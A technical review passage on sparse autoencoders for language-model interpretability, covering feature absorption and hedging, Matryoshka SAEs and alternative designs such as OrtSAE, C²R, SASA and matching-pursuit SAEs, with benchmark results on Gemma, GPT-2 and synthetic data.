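Artificial data removes the need to estimate a feature's direction with a probe. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) presents a benchmark with 16,384 known features in a 768-dimensional space. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Each tree has one root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, and a feature can be present only if its parent is. Siblings never appear together, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. Inputs contain 34 features on average.

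Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing dictionaries with only 4,096 latents, because they expect SAEs for real language models to have fewer latents than the model has features. One score is the average cosine similarity between the directions of latents and the features they are paired with. Another is each latent's F1 score as a detector for the feature it most resembles.

The best SAEs reached an average F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for linear probes. Every feature here is a direction by design, so the shortfall must come from the SAEs. In real models, it could instead come from concepts that aren't directions. At higher L0, latents missed fewer cases but produced more false positives, as in Gemma Scope.

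Neither score isolates absorption. A parent's latent may fail to fire on some inputs because a child's latent has absorbed the parent feature, or because a dictionary with only a quarter as many latents as features has mixed several features together. The benchmark records which features are present, so researchers could count the inputs on which a child's latent fires instead of the parent's, but the standard scores don't include this count. The results also depend on the chosen trees, and nobody knows how deep or how common hierarchies are in a real model.

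### Are the scores reliable?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six SAEBench measures but left out absorption because he considered it a diagnostic for one specific failure, not a measure of overall quality. The study's findings about noise and validity therefore don't cover the absorption score.

Two of those scores did especially badly. Both measure how well a dictionary separates concepts:

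- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two concepts, such as profession and gender. It removes the latents for one and measures how much better the classifier detects the other.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents for one category and checks whether only that category's classifier gets worse.

Chanin ran targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and spurious correlation removal (SCR) five times each on the same Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the random seed. With 50 latents removed, the standard deviation of the TPP score was 23% of its mean. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. On data from SynthSAEBench, a dictionary of the true features had a lower SCR score than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

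The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets. Its score varied by only 0.2% between seeds, but it still distinguished poorly between variants of the same SAE design.

These results are still a reason for caution about absorption. *SAEBench* found that absorption and SCR differed most clearly between designs, and SCR then failed Chanin's checks. A large difference between designs therefore does not by itself show that a score is valid. Absorption scores also vary widely within a single dictionary. For the Gemma Scope dictionary that Gupte and colleagues tested, the standard deviation across letters was 0.103, close to the mean of 0.106.

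### Beyond spelling

The theory of absorption applies whenever one feature implies another, not only to letters. *SAEBench* gives "India" and "Asia", and "pig" and "mammal", as examples. The gap at "Lily" in a latent for female words suggests that absorption also affects features for meaning. But the rates for spelling and meaning may differ, because exceptions to the implication limit absorption in the toy model. "Short" always starts with S, whereas "apple" can refer to a fruit or a company. Meaning is also harder to label than spelling because it depends on context.

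Dvořák tried both kinds of test on other properties of tokens. Last letters gave results similar to first letters. The two kinds of test gave different results for capitalization, the only non-letter property with enough examples for a firm result. A projection test found one dominant substitute latent for 12% of the candidate tokens, compared with 3% for a random direction and 53% for spelling. The ablation test found none among 727 candidates in Gemma 2 2B or 273 in Gemma 2 9B.

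The larger model correctly identified whether a word was capitalized 91% of the time, and the ablation test detected absorption of spelling at the same layer, so neither a lack of ability nor a broken test explains the zeros. Dvořák concludes that projection overstates absorption here, perhaps because the dictionary spreads capitalization over several latents. The ablation test may also understate absorption, since it doesn't count gaps that several latents fill together. The evidence comes from one property and one family of SAEs, and capitalization, like spelling, concerns a word's form rather than its meaning.

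In a related test on semantic hierarchies, Peng and colleagues used F1 scores to measure how well single latents detected continents, countries and biological groups. Absorption would lower these scores, but so would a latent's failure to learn the category. To tell the two apart, researchers would also need to check whether another latent supplies the missing direction. The projection method could do this for "mammal", given a good probe and reliable labels. The ablation method would also need a prompt that makes the model use the category.

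A test that didn't require labels could cover far more concepts. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for the mismatch between encoder and decoder directions that absorption produces, though they note that it could have other causes. The post *looking for feature absorption automatically* proposes searching for pairs of latents that have similar effects on the model's output but never fire on the same token, as "short" and "starts with S" would after absorption. It reports that the method doesn't work in practice.

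## Matryoshka sparse autoencoders

An ordinary SAE always trains with its whole dictionary available, so its "starts with S" latent can fail to fire on "short" when a more specific latent fires instead. Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, to prevent this. Its latents have a fixed order, and during training the first few thousand must reconstruct the input without the rest. In that reconstruction, a specific latent further back can't make up for a general latent near the front that fails to fire.

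### The nested loss

The designer picks several increasing sizes, m₁ < m₂ < … < m_n, where m_n is the full width of the dictionary. The first mᵢ latents form a *prefix*, and each prefix contains all the shorter ones. For each prefix, the decoder adds up the directions of the firing latents in that prefix, plus the usual offset, which gives a reconstruction âᵢ. Training minimizes the sum of the errors:

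‖a − â₁‖² + ‖a − â₂‖² + … + ‖a − â_n‖²

The loss also includes a small term to revive dead latents, as in a TopK SAE. If the only prefix is the whole dictionary, the rest of the loss is the ordinary reconstruction loss.

The earliest latents contribute to every term of the sum, while the last ones contribute only to the final term. Training therefore lowers the loss most by placing features that matter on many inputs near the front. A parent is present at least as often as its child, so if the two are about equally strong, the parent's latent should usually come before the child's.

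One training step looks like this:

```
values  = BatchTopK(encode(a))
rebuilt = decoder offset
loss    = 0

for each group of latents, from first to last:
    rebuilt = rebuilt + (values × decoder directions) for this group
    loss    = loss + squared length of (a − rebuilt)

loss = loss + term that revives dead latents
adjust all weights slightly to lower the loss
```

Here, a group is the set of latents that one prefix adds to the previous one. The encoder runs once, and BatchTopK selects the active latents from the whole dictionary, so the designer doesn't control how many active latents fall in each group. In one SAE with 36,864 latents, an input activated 32 latents on average, 22 of them among the first 2,304.

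The prefix sizes can be fixed or drawn at random for each batch, with short prefixes more likely than long ones. Random sizes vary where the boundaries fall in the order of latents, which could make the progression from general to specific smoother. Bussmann and colleagues tested both on dictionaries with about 16,000 latents and found that random prefixes did about as well as fixed ones, but slightly worse on two benchmarks. They used fixed prefixes for their main experiments.

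### Why absorption stops paying off

This example uses the parent direction f₁ and child direction f₂ from the earlier proof. It assumes that the inner prefix contains only the parent's latent, the outer prefix contains both latents, and the L1 penalty applies to each prefix. The table gives the loss on the input f₁ + f₂, which contains both features.

| | Separate latents | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
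| Inner prefix: error | 1 | 2 |
| Inner prefix: L1 | 1 | 0 |
| Outer prefix: error | 0 | 0 |
| Outer prefix: L1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total loss | 1 + 3λ | 2 + λ |

With separate latents, the inner prefix reconstructs f₁ and misses only f₂. With absorption, the parent's latent does not fire, so the inner prefix misses both. Separate latents have the lower loss when 1 + 3λ < 2 + λ, or λ < 1/2. In an ordinary SAE, the loss is 2λ with separate latents and λ with absorption, so absorption has the lower loss for any positive λ.

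Partial absorption can still lower the loss a little. If the parent's latent has the value 1 − δ on these inputs and the child's latent supplies the rest, the total loss is 1 + δ² + λ(3 − 2δ), which is lowest at δ = λ. With λ = 0.1, the parent's latent would lose a tenth of its value when the child is present, rather than all of it.

The same reasoning applies to a BatchTopK SAE, although it has no L1 penalty. Absorption frees one latent for other uses, but silencing the parent's latent adds to the error of every prefix that contains the parent without the child. If the parent is in the first of five groups and the child is in the last, the loss counts the missing direction four times.

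The protection against absorption depends on the order of the latents. If parent and child are in the same group, no prefix contains the parent without the child, and the loss favors absorption as much as before. A child can also end up ahead of its parent if it is much stronger. An unrepresented feature adds its frequency times its squared strength to the average error, so a child with strength 3 on 10% of inputs adds 0.9, while a parent with strength 1 on 40% of inputs adds 0.4. If an inner prefix has room for only one latent, the error would be lower if that latent represented the child, and the latent could also include the parent's direction.

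### Tests on artificial data and children's stories

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial features arranged in a tree, where a child could appear only if its parent did. They trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 latents, on 20-dimensional activations. Both used ReLU and an L1 penalty. For the Matryoshka SAE, they sampled ten random prefixes per batch.

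The ordinary SAE's latents for parent features stopped firing when a child feature was present, while the Matryoshka SAE's kept firing. Each Matryoshka latent's decoder direction closely matched one true feature and overlapped slightly with others. The dictionary had exactly one latent per true feature, which is unrealistically favorable.

In the TinyStories model, an ordinary SAE's latent for female words did not fire on "Lily". A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a female-words latent that did, along with separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue". This is one hand-picked concept, but it is useful evidence because nearly all the measurements on larger models concern spelling.

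### Results on Gemma 2 2B

In the main experiment, Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens of text. The SAEs had 65,536 latents and prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. They were compared with six other designs from *SAEBench*, trained with the same hyperparameters on the same data in the same order. The table compares the Matryoshka SAE with a BatchTopK SAE, which differs from it only in the loss, at an L0 of 40.

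| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption score on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The absorption score comes from an early release of *SAEBench*, so it isn't comparable with rates from the ablation test. The gap between the two designs is still very large. The Matryoshka SAE also reduced ordinary splitting, as it used fewer latents per letter.

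Some loss of reconstruction quality is expected, because absorption and splitting are efficient ways to use a limited number of active latents. The two-point loss also seems to have little effect on the language model's performance. When Bussmann and colleagues fed the reconstructions back into Gemma, it predicted the next token about as well as with other designs, especially at a higher L0. The larger drawback was training time, which rose by about 50% with five prefixes.

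Matryoshka SAEs also clearly beat the other designs at concept removal, but the two scores for this, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, are the ones that later failed Chanin's checks. Sparse probing is more trustworthy. On 35 classification tasks, on topics such as professions, sentiment and programming languages, the best single latent from a Matryoshka SAE beat the best from a BatchTopK SAE at every L0, and beat the best from every other design at low L0.

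The Matryoshka latents also shared less with one another than the BatchTopK latents did. In a separate comparison, Bussmann and colleagues trained meta-SAEs, which break decoder directions down into common parts, on the largest dictionaries. The parts explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42% in the Matryoshka directions. One would expect a lower figure if the parent has its own latent, because the children's latents then don't each have to include a copy of its direction. Language models explained the latents' behavior about equally well for both designs.

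### Width, levels and weights

Bussmann and colleagues also trained Matryoshka SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents to see whether nesting removes the drawbacks of a wide dictionary. Almost every Matryoshka score stayed the same or improved with width, while the scores of other designs often got worse. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls Matryoshka SAEs the exception to the finding that absorption worsens with width. That claim slightly overstates the *SAEBench* result.

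Further experiments, on 200 million tokens each, suggest that nesting offers a trade-off that designers can adjust:

- **Number of prefixes.** With three prefixes instead of five, the reconstructions preserved Gemma's predictions better, but absorption was worse. With ten, absorption improved slightly, while predictions and the latents' interpretability got much worse.
- **Weights.** Giving each prefix a weight in proportion to the number of latents it adds brought Gemma's predictions up to the level of a BatchTopK SAE, but increased absorption.
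- **Separate training.** Normally, the errors of the larger prefixes also influence how the early latents develop. Blocking this influence reduced absorption at low L0 but worsened predictions and sparse probing.

The separate-training result also shows that standard training doesn't isolate early latents from later ones. Later latents don't enter an earlier prefix's reconstruction, but the early latents are also trained to help reconstruct the input in larger prefixes, which include later latents. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026), which applies Matryoshka SAEs to a recommender system's data, makes a common simplification when it says that later latents can't change earlier prefixes and that this prevents absorption.

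Nesting didn't help on a small model trained to play chess, where researchers know which facts about the board a dictionary should contain. Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as other designs at low L0 and slightly worse at high L0. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that a high L0 may not make sense for this model, whose activations have only 512 dimensions.

### Feature hedging

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues argue that narrow SAEs don't represent general features correctly, contrary to an assumption behind nesting. The inner prefixes of a Matryoshka SAE are themselves narrow SAEs, so they are prone to hedging, in which the parent's latent includes part of any child that the prefix leaves out.

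Suppose a dictionary has one latent, and the child is present on 20% of the inputs that contain the parent. If the latent adds the same vector whenever the parent is present, the vector with the smallest squared error is the average of those inputs:

0.8 f₁ + 0.2 (f₁ + f₂) = f₁ + 0.2 f₂

Adding f₁ alone gives an average error of 0.20 on these inputs. Adding f₁ + 0.2 f₂ lowers it to 0.16, because the small error this adds on the four-fifths of inputs without the child is less in total than the error it removes on the rest. If the latent's value can vary, the error falls slightly further, and the best mixture contains about 0.24 units of the child for each unit of the parent. Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on such data and found a ratio of about a quarter in both the encoder and the decoder.

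A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help in this case. The child never appears without its parent, so including some of the child doesn't make the latent fire on any additional inputs.

Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. When Chanin and colleagues made the two features tend to occur together, the SAE's single latent included some of the second feature under a weak sparsity penalty but not under a strong one. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, whatever the penalty. An SAE with two latents recovered both features correctly in each case.

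The table sets out how hedging differs from absorption.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | pressure for sparsity | pressure for accurate reconstruction |
| Does the child have a latent? | yes | no |
| Effect on the parent's encoder direction | subtracts some of the child's direction | adds some of the child's direction |
| Effect on the parent's decoder direction | none | adds some of the child's direction |
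| Worse in | wide dictionaries | narrow dictionaries |

In a Matryoshka SAE, the child has a latent only in the outer prefix. The outer prefix discourages hedging, because on inputs without the child, no latent can subtract the unwanted part of the child's direction. If both prefixes count equally in the example above and the parent's latent always has the value 1, the best amount of the child's direction to include in the parent's latent falls from 0.2 to about 0.11. Nesting therefore leaves some of the child in the parent's latent even when the dictionary has room for both features.

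An absorption score doesn't measure this problem. The test checks for cases where a parent's latent fails to fire, but a latent that includes part of the child's direction fires more strongly when the child is present. The score of 0.05 on Gemma is therefore good evidence that the first-letter latents fire when they should, but not that their directions are free of child features.

### Hedging in language models

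Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it. If the old latents had included parts of features that lacked their own latent, they should lose those parts once the new latents represent those features. The *hedging degree* measures how far the old decoder directions move along the new latents' directions, minus how far they move along random directions. They compared against a copy of the SAE trained for just as long without the extra latents, to rule out changes that would have happened anyway.

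The test uses decoder directions because a shift there is a sign of hedging and not of absorption.

Among SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in those with about 4,000 latents or fewer. It fell steeply as width increased but was still present at 65,536 latents. L0 made much less difference. The smallest prefix that Bussmann and colleagues used on Gemma has 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging is severe. However, Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in ordinary SAEs, and a prefix whose latents also serve larger prefixes should show somewhat less hedging than a separate SAE of the same size.

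They also added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents and looked at which old latent changed most. The new latent fired on references to CSS style sheets. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used to link to style sheets and other files. Hedging predicts this loss for a parent whose child previously had no latent, though this is only one example.

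### Reweighting the levels

Absorption and hedging push the parent's encoder in opposite directions, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make them cancel out. Their *balance Matryoshka SAE* multiplies the loss of each prefix by a weight β. A weight of 1 on every prefix gives the standard Matryoshka SAE, and a weight of 0 on every prefix except the largest gives an ordinary SAE.

They tested this on one parent and three children, each present on 15% of the inputs that contained the parent. The inner prefix held only the parent's latent. With β = 0, the SAE showed absorption. When only the inner loss trained the parent's latent, the SAE showed hedging. With β = 0.25, it recovered all four features almost perfectly. Training started from the correct solution, so this result shows that the solution is nearly stable at that weight. It doesn't show that an SAE would find the solution without starting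 there.

A single weight β can't suit every child when the children differ in frequency. When the three children were present on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, the best β was about 0.17, but the parent's latent still included a little of the most common child and was slightly suppressed by the rarest. The children of real concepts vary widely in frequency, so Chanin and colleagues suggest that a separate weight for each latent might work better.

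For Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The largest prefix had a weight of 1, and each smaller prefix had a fixed fraction of the next larger one's weight. A fraction of about 0.75, which gives the smallest prefix a weight of 0.32, produced better results on sparse probing, feature splitting and targeted probe perturbation than either an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE, and absorption remained low. However, spurious correlation removal worked better with larger weights on the inner prefixes, which they couldn't explain.

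This seems to conflict with Bussmann and colleagues' finding that equal weights were best. But they preferred equal weights because of scores for absorption and spurious correlation removal, which both reward strong inner prefixes and don't penalize hedging. The best weights depend on which distortion matters more for the task.

### Other problems with inner prefixes

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found less consistent benefits than Bussmann and colleagues did. On artificial hierarchies, Matryoshka SAEs reduced absorption in only some runs, and in those runs they introduced negative correlations between features at the same level. Hedging could explain these correlations. If a parent's latent contains a little of each of its three children, then on an input with only one child, that child's latent has to cancel the contributions of the other two, so its direction would contain negative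 amounts of them.

*SAE++* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, argues that mistakes in a Matryoshka SAE's early latents spread to larger prefixes. An early direction might help reconstruction without matching any meaningful concept, and every larger prefix would still have to use it. *SAE++* proposes a cascade of SAEs that don't share directions between levels, and proves that its total semantic error is no larger than a Matryoshka SAE's. The proof assumes that both designs make the same number of mistakes at each level, so the result could reverse if nesting makes early mistakes rarer.

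Zhang identifies a possible drawback for the children. In that model, each child combines the direction it shares with its parent and a direction of its own with length α. Once the inner prefix has a latent for the parent, firing a latent for the child's own direction adds λ to the loss and removes an error of α², so it helps only when λ is below α². In the earlier example with three children and α = 0.5, the specific concepts would disappear at a penalty of 0.25 instead of 0.375.

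The argument depends on the innermost latent matching the parent, and Zhang notes that this needs an extra assumption. In the artificial data, the average input contains the parent and some of every child, so the innermost latent could be a mixture of them, as it is in hedging.

Even when its latents are clean, a Matryoshka SAE only orders them from general to specific. *Tree SAE* points out that this order doesn't show which latents are parents of which.

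### A version that nests sparsity instead of width

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) independently developed a different Matryoshka SAE in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*. They applied it to CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same space. Their SAE reconstructs each input several times, using the 2 strongest latents, then the 4 strongest, then the 8 strongest, and so on up to the whole dictionary. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the reconstruction errors.

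On CLIP's image data, this balanced sparsity and accuracy better than ReLU or TopK SAEs did. One version explained more than 99% of the variance with 83% of its latents inactive. About 1,000 of its 6,144 latents were still active, far more than in the SAEs for Gemma. Zaigrajew and colleagues matched more than 120 latents to named concepts, such as "smile", and used them to test a classifier that predicted a person's gender from a photo. Strengthening "bearded" or "glasses" pushed the classifier's answer towards male.

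Despite the shared name, there is no reason to expect this design to prevent absorption. Its small sets contain whichever latents are strongest on a particular input, so no latent is trained to reconstruct inputs without more specific latents available. The loss on the smallest set even favors absorption. In the two-feature example, if only one latent may fire on f₁ + f₂, a latent that combines both features reconstructs the input exactly, while the parent's latent alone leaves an error of 1.

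Zaigrajew and colleagues did not measure absorption. Their evidence for a hierarchy is that reconstruction improves steadily as the SAE uses more latents, from strongest to weakest. This shows that the SAE works at many levels of sparsity, but it does not establish a hierarchy, because the strongest latent on an input need not be the most general one.

### Distilling a stable core

Like other SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs learn partly different latents from different random starting points. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) looked for general latents that remain useful each time training restarts.

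They began with a published Matryoshka SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each latent in the smallest prefix, they estimated how strongly it affected Gemma's next-token predictions. They kept the smallest set of latents that accounted for 90% of the total effect, called it the *core*, and trained a new SAE around it. They copied only the core's encoder directions into the new SAE, froze them, and trained everything else from scratch. They ran seven such cycles, and 197 latents were in the core in both of the last two.

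A control SAE with a core of 197 random directions almost stopped using its core during training, while the SAE with the distilled core kept using it. The selected directions are therefore useful beyond the SAE that produced them, but they aren't necessarily the model's true general features. Because the decoder starts afresh each time, a latent can also keep its encoder direction while its contribution to the reconstruction changes.

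SAEs with the distilled core had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs and did better on RAVEL, which tests whether an SAE separates different facts about the same thing, such as a city's country and its continent. In the main experiments, core latents didn't count towards the sparsity limit. That alone would reduce absorption, because turning off a core latent doesn't make room for another latent, but the results were similar when the limit included the core. At the lowest L0 values, the latents became much harder to interpret. Finding the core also takes several full training runs, although later SAEs can reuse it without repeating them.

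### Adoption in Gemma Scope 2

Researchers have applied Matryoshka SAEs beyond language models. *VFUSE* (2026), for example, uses one with weighted prefixes to look for signs of harmful function in a model's representations of proteins. The largest use so far is *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's second collection of open SAEs. It includes SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. These SAEs combine JumpReLU with a Matryoshka loss, and some have about a million latents.

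Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page presents Matryoshka training as a way to detect more useful concepts and fix flaws in SAEs. The technical paper offers little evidence on this, with no absorption scores and no comparison with the same SAEs trained without nesting. In its only test of the nested loss, on Gemma 3 1B, early latents fired more often than later ones, though not in strict order of frequency. The loss should produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that the frequent latents fire wherever they should.

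McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses Matryoshka SAEs on all five model sizes. It describes them as known to reduce absorption, but cites the earlier experiments by Bussmann and colleagues for this.

Another part of the training may work against very general latents. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on latents that fire too often, and it could eliminate every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. If it does, a concept present on 15% of tokens can't have a single latent that fires on all of them. The SAE has to split the concept among several latents or miss some of those tokens, even if the latents come early in the order.

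## Other training methods that reduce absorption

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but they reconstruct activations less accurately and take longer to train. Other designs avoid nesting and instead add a penalty to the loss, sort latents into groups, or change how the encoder chooses which latents fire.

### Penalizing similar decoder directions

When a child's latent absorbs its parent, the two decoder directions become more alike than the features themselves. If the features are perpendicular, full absorption raises the cosine similarity between the two latents from 0 to 0.71. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, therefore add this penalty to the loss of a BatchTopK SAE:

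γ × average over all latents i of (largest cosine similarity between dᵢ and any other dⱼ)²

Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. A dictionary with 65,536 latents has about two billion pairs, so OrtSAE randomly divides the latents into eight blocks at each step and compares only latents in the same block. Any two latents land in the same block about once in eight steps. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalizes every pair.

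OrtSAE had 65% less absorption than an ordinary SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 70. The table shows results for layer 20 of two models.

| | Gemma 2 2B: absorption | Gemma 2 2B: variance explained | Llama 3 8B: absorption | Llama 3 8B: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.220 | 84.3% | 0.148 | 76.9% |
| OrtSAE | 0.095 | 83.6% | 0.070 | 76.2% |
| Matryoshka | 0.015 | 81.1% | 0.022 | 72.2% |

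OrtSAE removes about half of the absorption in these models and loses less than one point of explained variance. Matryoshka SAEs remove much more absorption but lose three to five points.

One BatchTopK latent fires only on the word "Queen". Korznikov and colleagues rebuilt its direction almost exactly from two OrtSAE latents, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles. We would expect this if the BatchTopK latent had absorbed the more general concept.

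The penalty depends only on each latent's similarity to its closest neighbor, so it can miss absorption. Gemma Scope's "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe direction. If a latent for a synonym such as "brief" were closer, the penalty would push "short" away from "brief" and might leave the first-letter component in place.

### Adding up activity across a batch

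In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) say absorption occurs because sparsity penalties treat each input separately. Their method, cross-sample consistency regularization (C²R), uses each latent's *batch norm*, the square root of the sum of its squared values over a batch of inputs.

Suppose a batch has 20 inputs that contain only the parent and 5 that contain both parent and child, all with strength one.

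| | L1 penalty | Sum of the two batch norms |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 25 + 5 = 30 | √25 + √5 = 7.24 |
| Full absorption | 20 + 5√2 = 27.07 | √20 + √10 = 7.63 |

The L1 penalty is lower with absorption, but the sum of batch norms is lower with separate latents. Penalizing the batch norms of all latents equally would also merge unrelated concepts, so Jin and colleagues weight the penalty by decoder similarity:

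C²R penalty = average over all latents i of ρᵢ² (Nᵢ + Nⱼ)

Latent j is the one whose decoder direction is closest to that of latent i. Nᵢ and Nⱼ are their batch norms, and ρᵢ is their cosine similarity, or zero if that is negative.

Batch norms alone don't rule out partial absorption. In the example, their sum is lowest when the child's latent supplies a third of the parent's direction. Jin and colleagues derive a general threshold above which more absorption always raises the sum. In a trained SAE, 88.1% of 4,555 absorbing pairs were above their threshold. The factor ρᵢ² discourages the remaining absorption because it reaches zero only when the directions are perpendicular. This part of the method works much like OrtSAE, but it penalizes latents that fire often or strongly more heavily.

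Jin and colleagues trained each design five times on Gemma 2 2B with k = 100. The average absorption score was 0.191 for BatchTopK, 0.082 for OrtSAE, 0.066 for C²R and 0.036 for Matryoshka. The confidence intervals for OrtSAE and C²R overlap, so the difference between their scores may be due to chance. C²R preserved Gemma's predictions as well as BatchTopK did, and 0.9% of its latents were dead, compared with 4.6% for OrtSAE.

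Removing the weighting by similarity lowered absorption slightly, but a score for how well the SAE preserves Gemma's predictions fell from 0.96 to 0.84. Doubling the strength of the full penalty also lowered absorption and made the predictions worse.

### Groups of latents for features with several dimensions

In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) question the assumption that every feature is a single direction. In Mistral 7B, for example, the activations for the months form a ring in calendar order, which takes at least two dimensions to represent.

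Suppose a feature has d dimensions but the SAE can use only k latents for it at a time, with k less than d. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the number of latents needed is at least

C · (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where t is the length of the feature's vectors, ε is the largest error allowed, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on ε. For a ring with d = 2 and k = 1, halving the error doubles this minimum, because each latent has to cover a shorter stretch of the ring. An L1 penalty encourages splitting even when the SAE can use enough latents. As with absorption, one latent that points between two directions costs less than a latent for each.

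Their design, SASA, replaces single latents with groups. Group k has an encoder matrix E_k, which produces several values, and a decoder matrix D_k with one direction per value. On each input, SASA keeps the s groups whose lists of values have the greatest length and sets the others to zero. Training minimizes

‖a − â‖² + λ × sum over all groups of ‖D_k E_k‖_*

The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. It discourages a group from using more dimensions than it needs.

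Dalili and Mahdavi tested SASA on GPT-2 Small with 4,096 groups of six directions, 20 of them active at a time. On the first-letter test, its full absorption rate was 8.7%, compared with 21.4% for BatchTopK, the best ordinary design. It is unusual for BatchTopK to beat Matryoshka, so comparing these figures with results from other models may be unreliable.

They also measured absorption in ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, countries and animals. The average score was 23.9% for SASA and 46.4% for the best alternative. This comparison favors SASA, because it treats each SASA group as one unit but counts an ordinary SAE's latents separately. If "weekday" and "Monday" share a group, neither can absorb the other. With groups of only two directions, SASA's score rose to 43.4%.

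The group's values do contain information about the individual concepts. A classifier using one group was 86.2% accurate at identifying which member of a family was present, compared with 68.9% for one using up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE. But the separate values have no guaranteed meaning, so a researcher who wants a "Monday" latent still has to find that direction within the group. SASA also preserved GPT-2's predictions slightly less well, and its groups were harder for language models to explain. A group of six directions also can't hold a parent like "starts with S" together with separate directions for thousands of words.

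### Choosing latents one at a time

An ordinary encoder computes every latent's value from the same activation vector. *From Flat to Hierarchical* introduced the matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE), which chooses latents in sequence. It uses the decoder directions, each of length one, for encoding as well:

1. Start with a remainder r equal to the activation vector minus the decoder's offset.
2. Find the latent whose direction d has the largest dot product with r.
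3. Set that latent's value to z = d · r.
4. Subtract zd from r, and return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is reached.

Each subtraction leaves a remainder perpendicular to the direction just used and reduces the squared error by z². An extra step therefore never makes the reconstruction worse, so researchers can change the number of active latents without retraining.

Suppose "cat" and "dog" are children of "pet". Their own directions are perpendicular to the "pet" direction but have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with each other. An activation contains "pet" with strength 1 and "cat" with strength 0.8. The table shows each latent's dot product with the remainder.

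| Step | "pet" | "cat" | "dog" | Latent chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.48 | "pet" |
| 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.48 | "cat" |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none needed |

Subtracting "pet" doesn't affect the "cat" part, because the two are perpendicular. Subtracting "cat" then removes the false response of "dog", which came only from its overlap with "cat". An encoder that computes all three dot products at once would need a threshold above 0.48 to keep "dog" from activating.

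*From Flat to Hierarchical* calls this arrangement *conditional orthogonality*. Directions at different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular, while those at the same level may overlap. The definition draws on work by Park and colleagues but is broader than the result described earlier, which concerns a parent and what its own child adds to it.

The main test used 20 artificial concepts, of which eleven were parents, and three of these had three children each. When siblings overlapped only a little, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parents into their children. Matryoshka SAEs separated the levels but distorted the similarities between siblings. Only the MP-SAE recovered both the levels and the similarities. When siblings overlapped strongly, the MP-SAE also failed to recover both, and at the highest overlap it separated the levels but did not preserve the similarities between siblings.

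On four image models, the MP-SAE also reconstructed activations better than other SAEs at the same sparsity. Its dictionary contained more overlapping directions than theirs, but the latents it chose for any one input overlapped less. MP-SAEs are slower, however, because one that uses k latents needs k encoder passes in sequence, as *Shaped SAEs* (2026) points out.

### Why the toy result may not carry over

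*Tree SAE* compared designs on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, using dictionaries of about 24,000 latents. The MP-SAE had the best reconstruction but did significantly worse than a plain TopK SAE on both absorption and splitting. Its latents were also more similar to one another and harder to interpret, especially when more of them were active. *Shaped SAEs* similarly reports that in language models, using the remainder to choose latents has improved reconstruction but not sparse probing or absorption.

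One likely reason is that a language model's activations contain far more overlapping features than the toy data did. In their benchmark with known features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that MP-SAEs use the noise from superposition to reconstruct better without learning the true features. After a few steps, the remainder consists partly of small overlaps between features. Any latent that points along the remainder reduces the error, whether or not its concept is present. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) suggests that this could lead an MP-SAE to learn duplicates of strong features, since using them to fit noise carries no extra penalty. Duplicates would count as splitting, and one could fail to fire where another fires instead.

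The encoder may also make absorption easier. In the earlier example of a TopK SAE with tied weights, the parent's latent had direction f₁ and the absorbing latent had direction (f₁ + f₂)/√2. An MP-SAE with these two latents also selects the absorbing latent first on the input f₁ + f₂. That latent reconstructs the input exactly, so the parent's latent stays inactive no matter how many steps are available.

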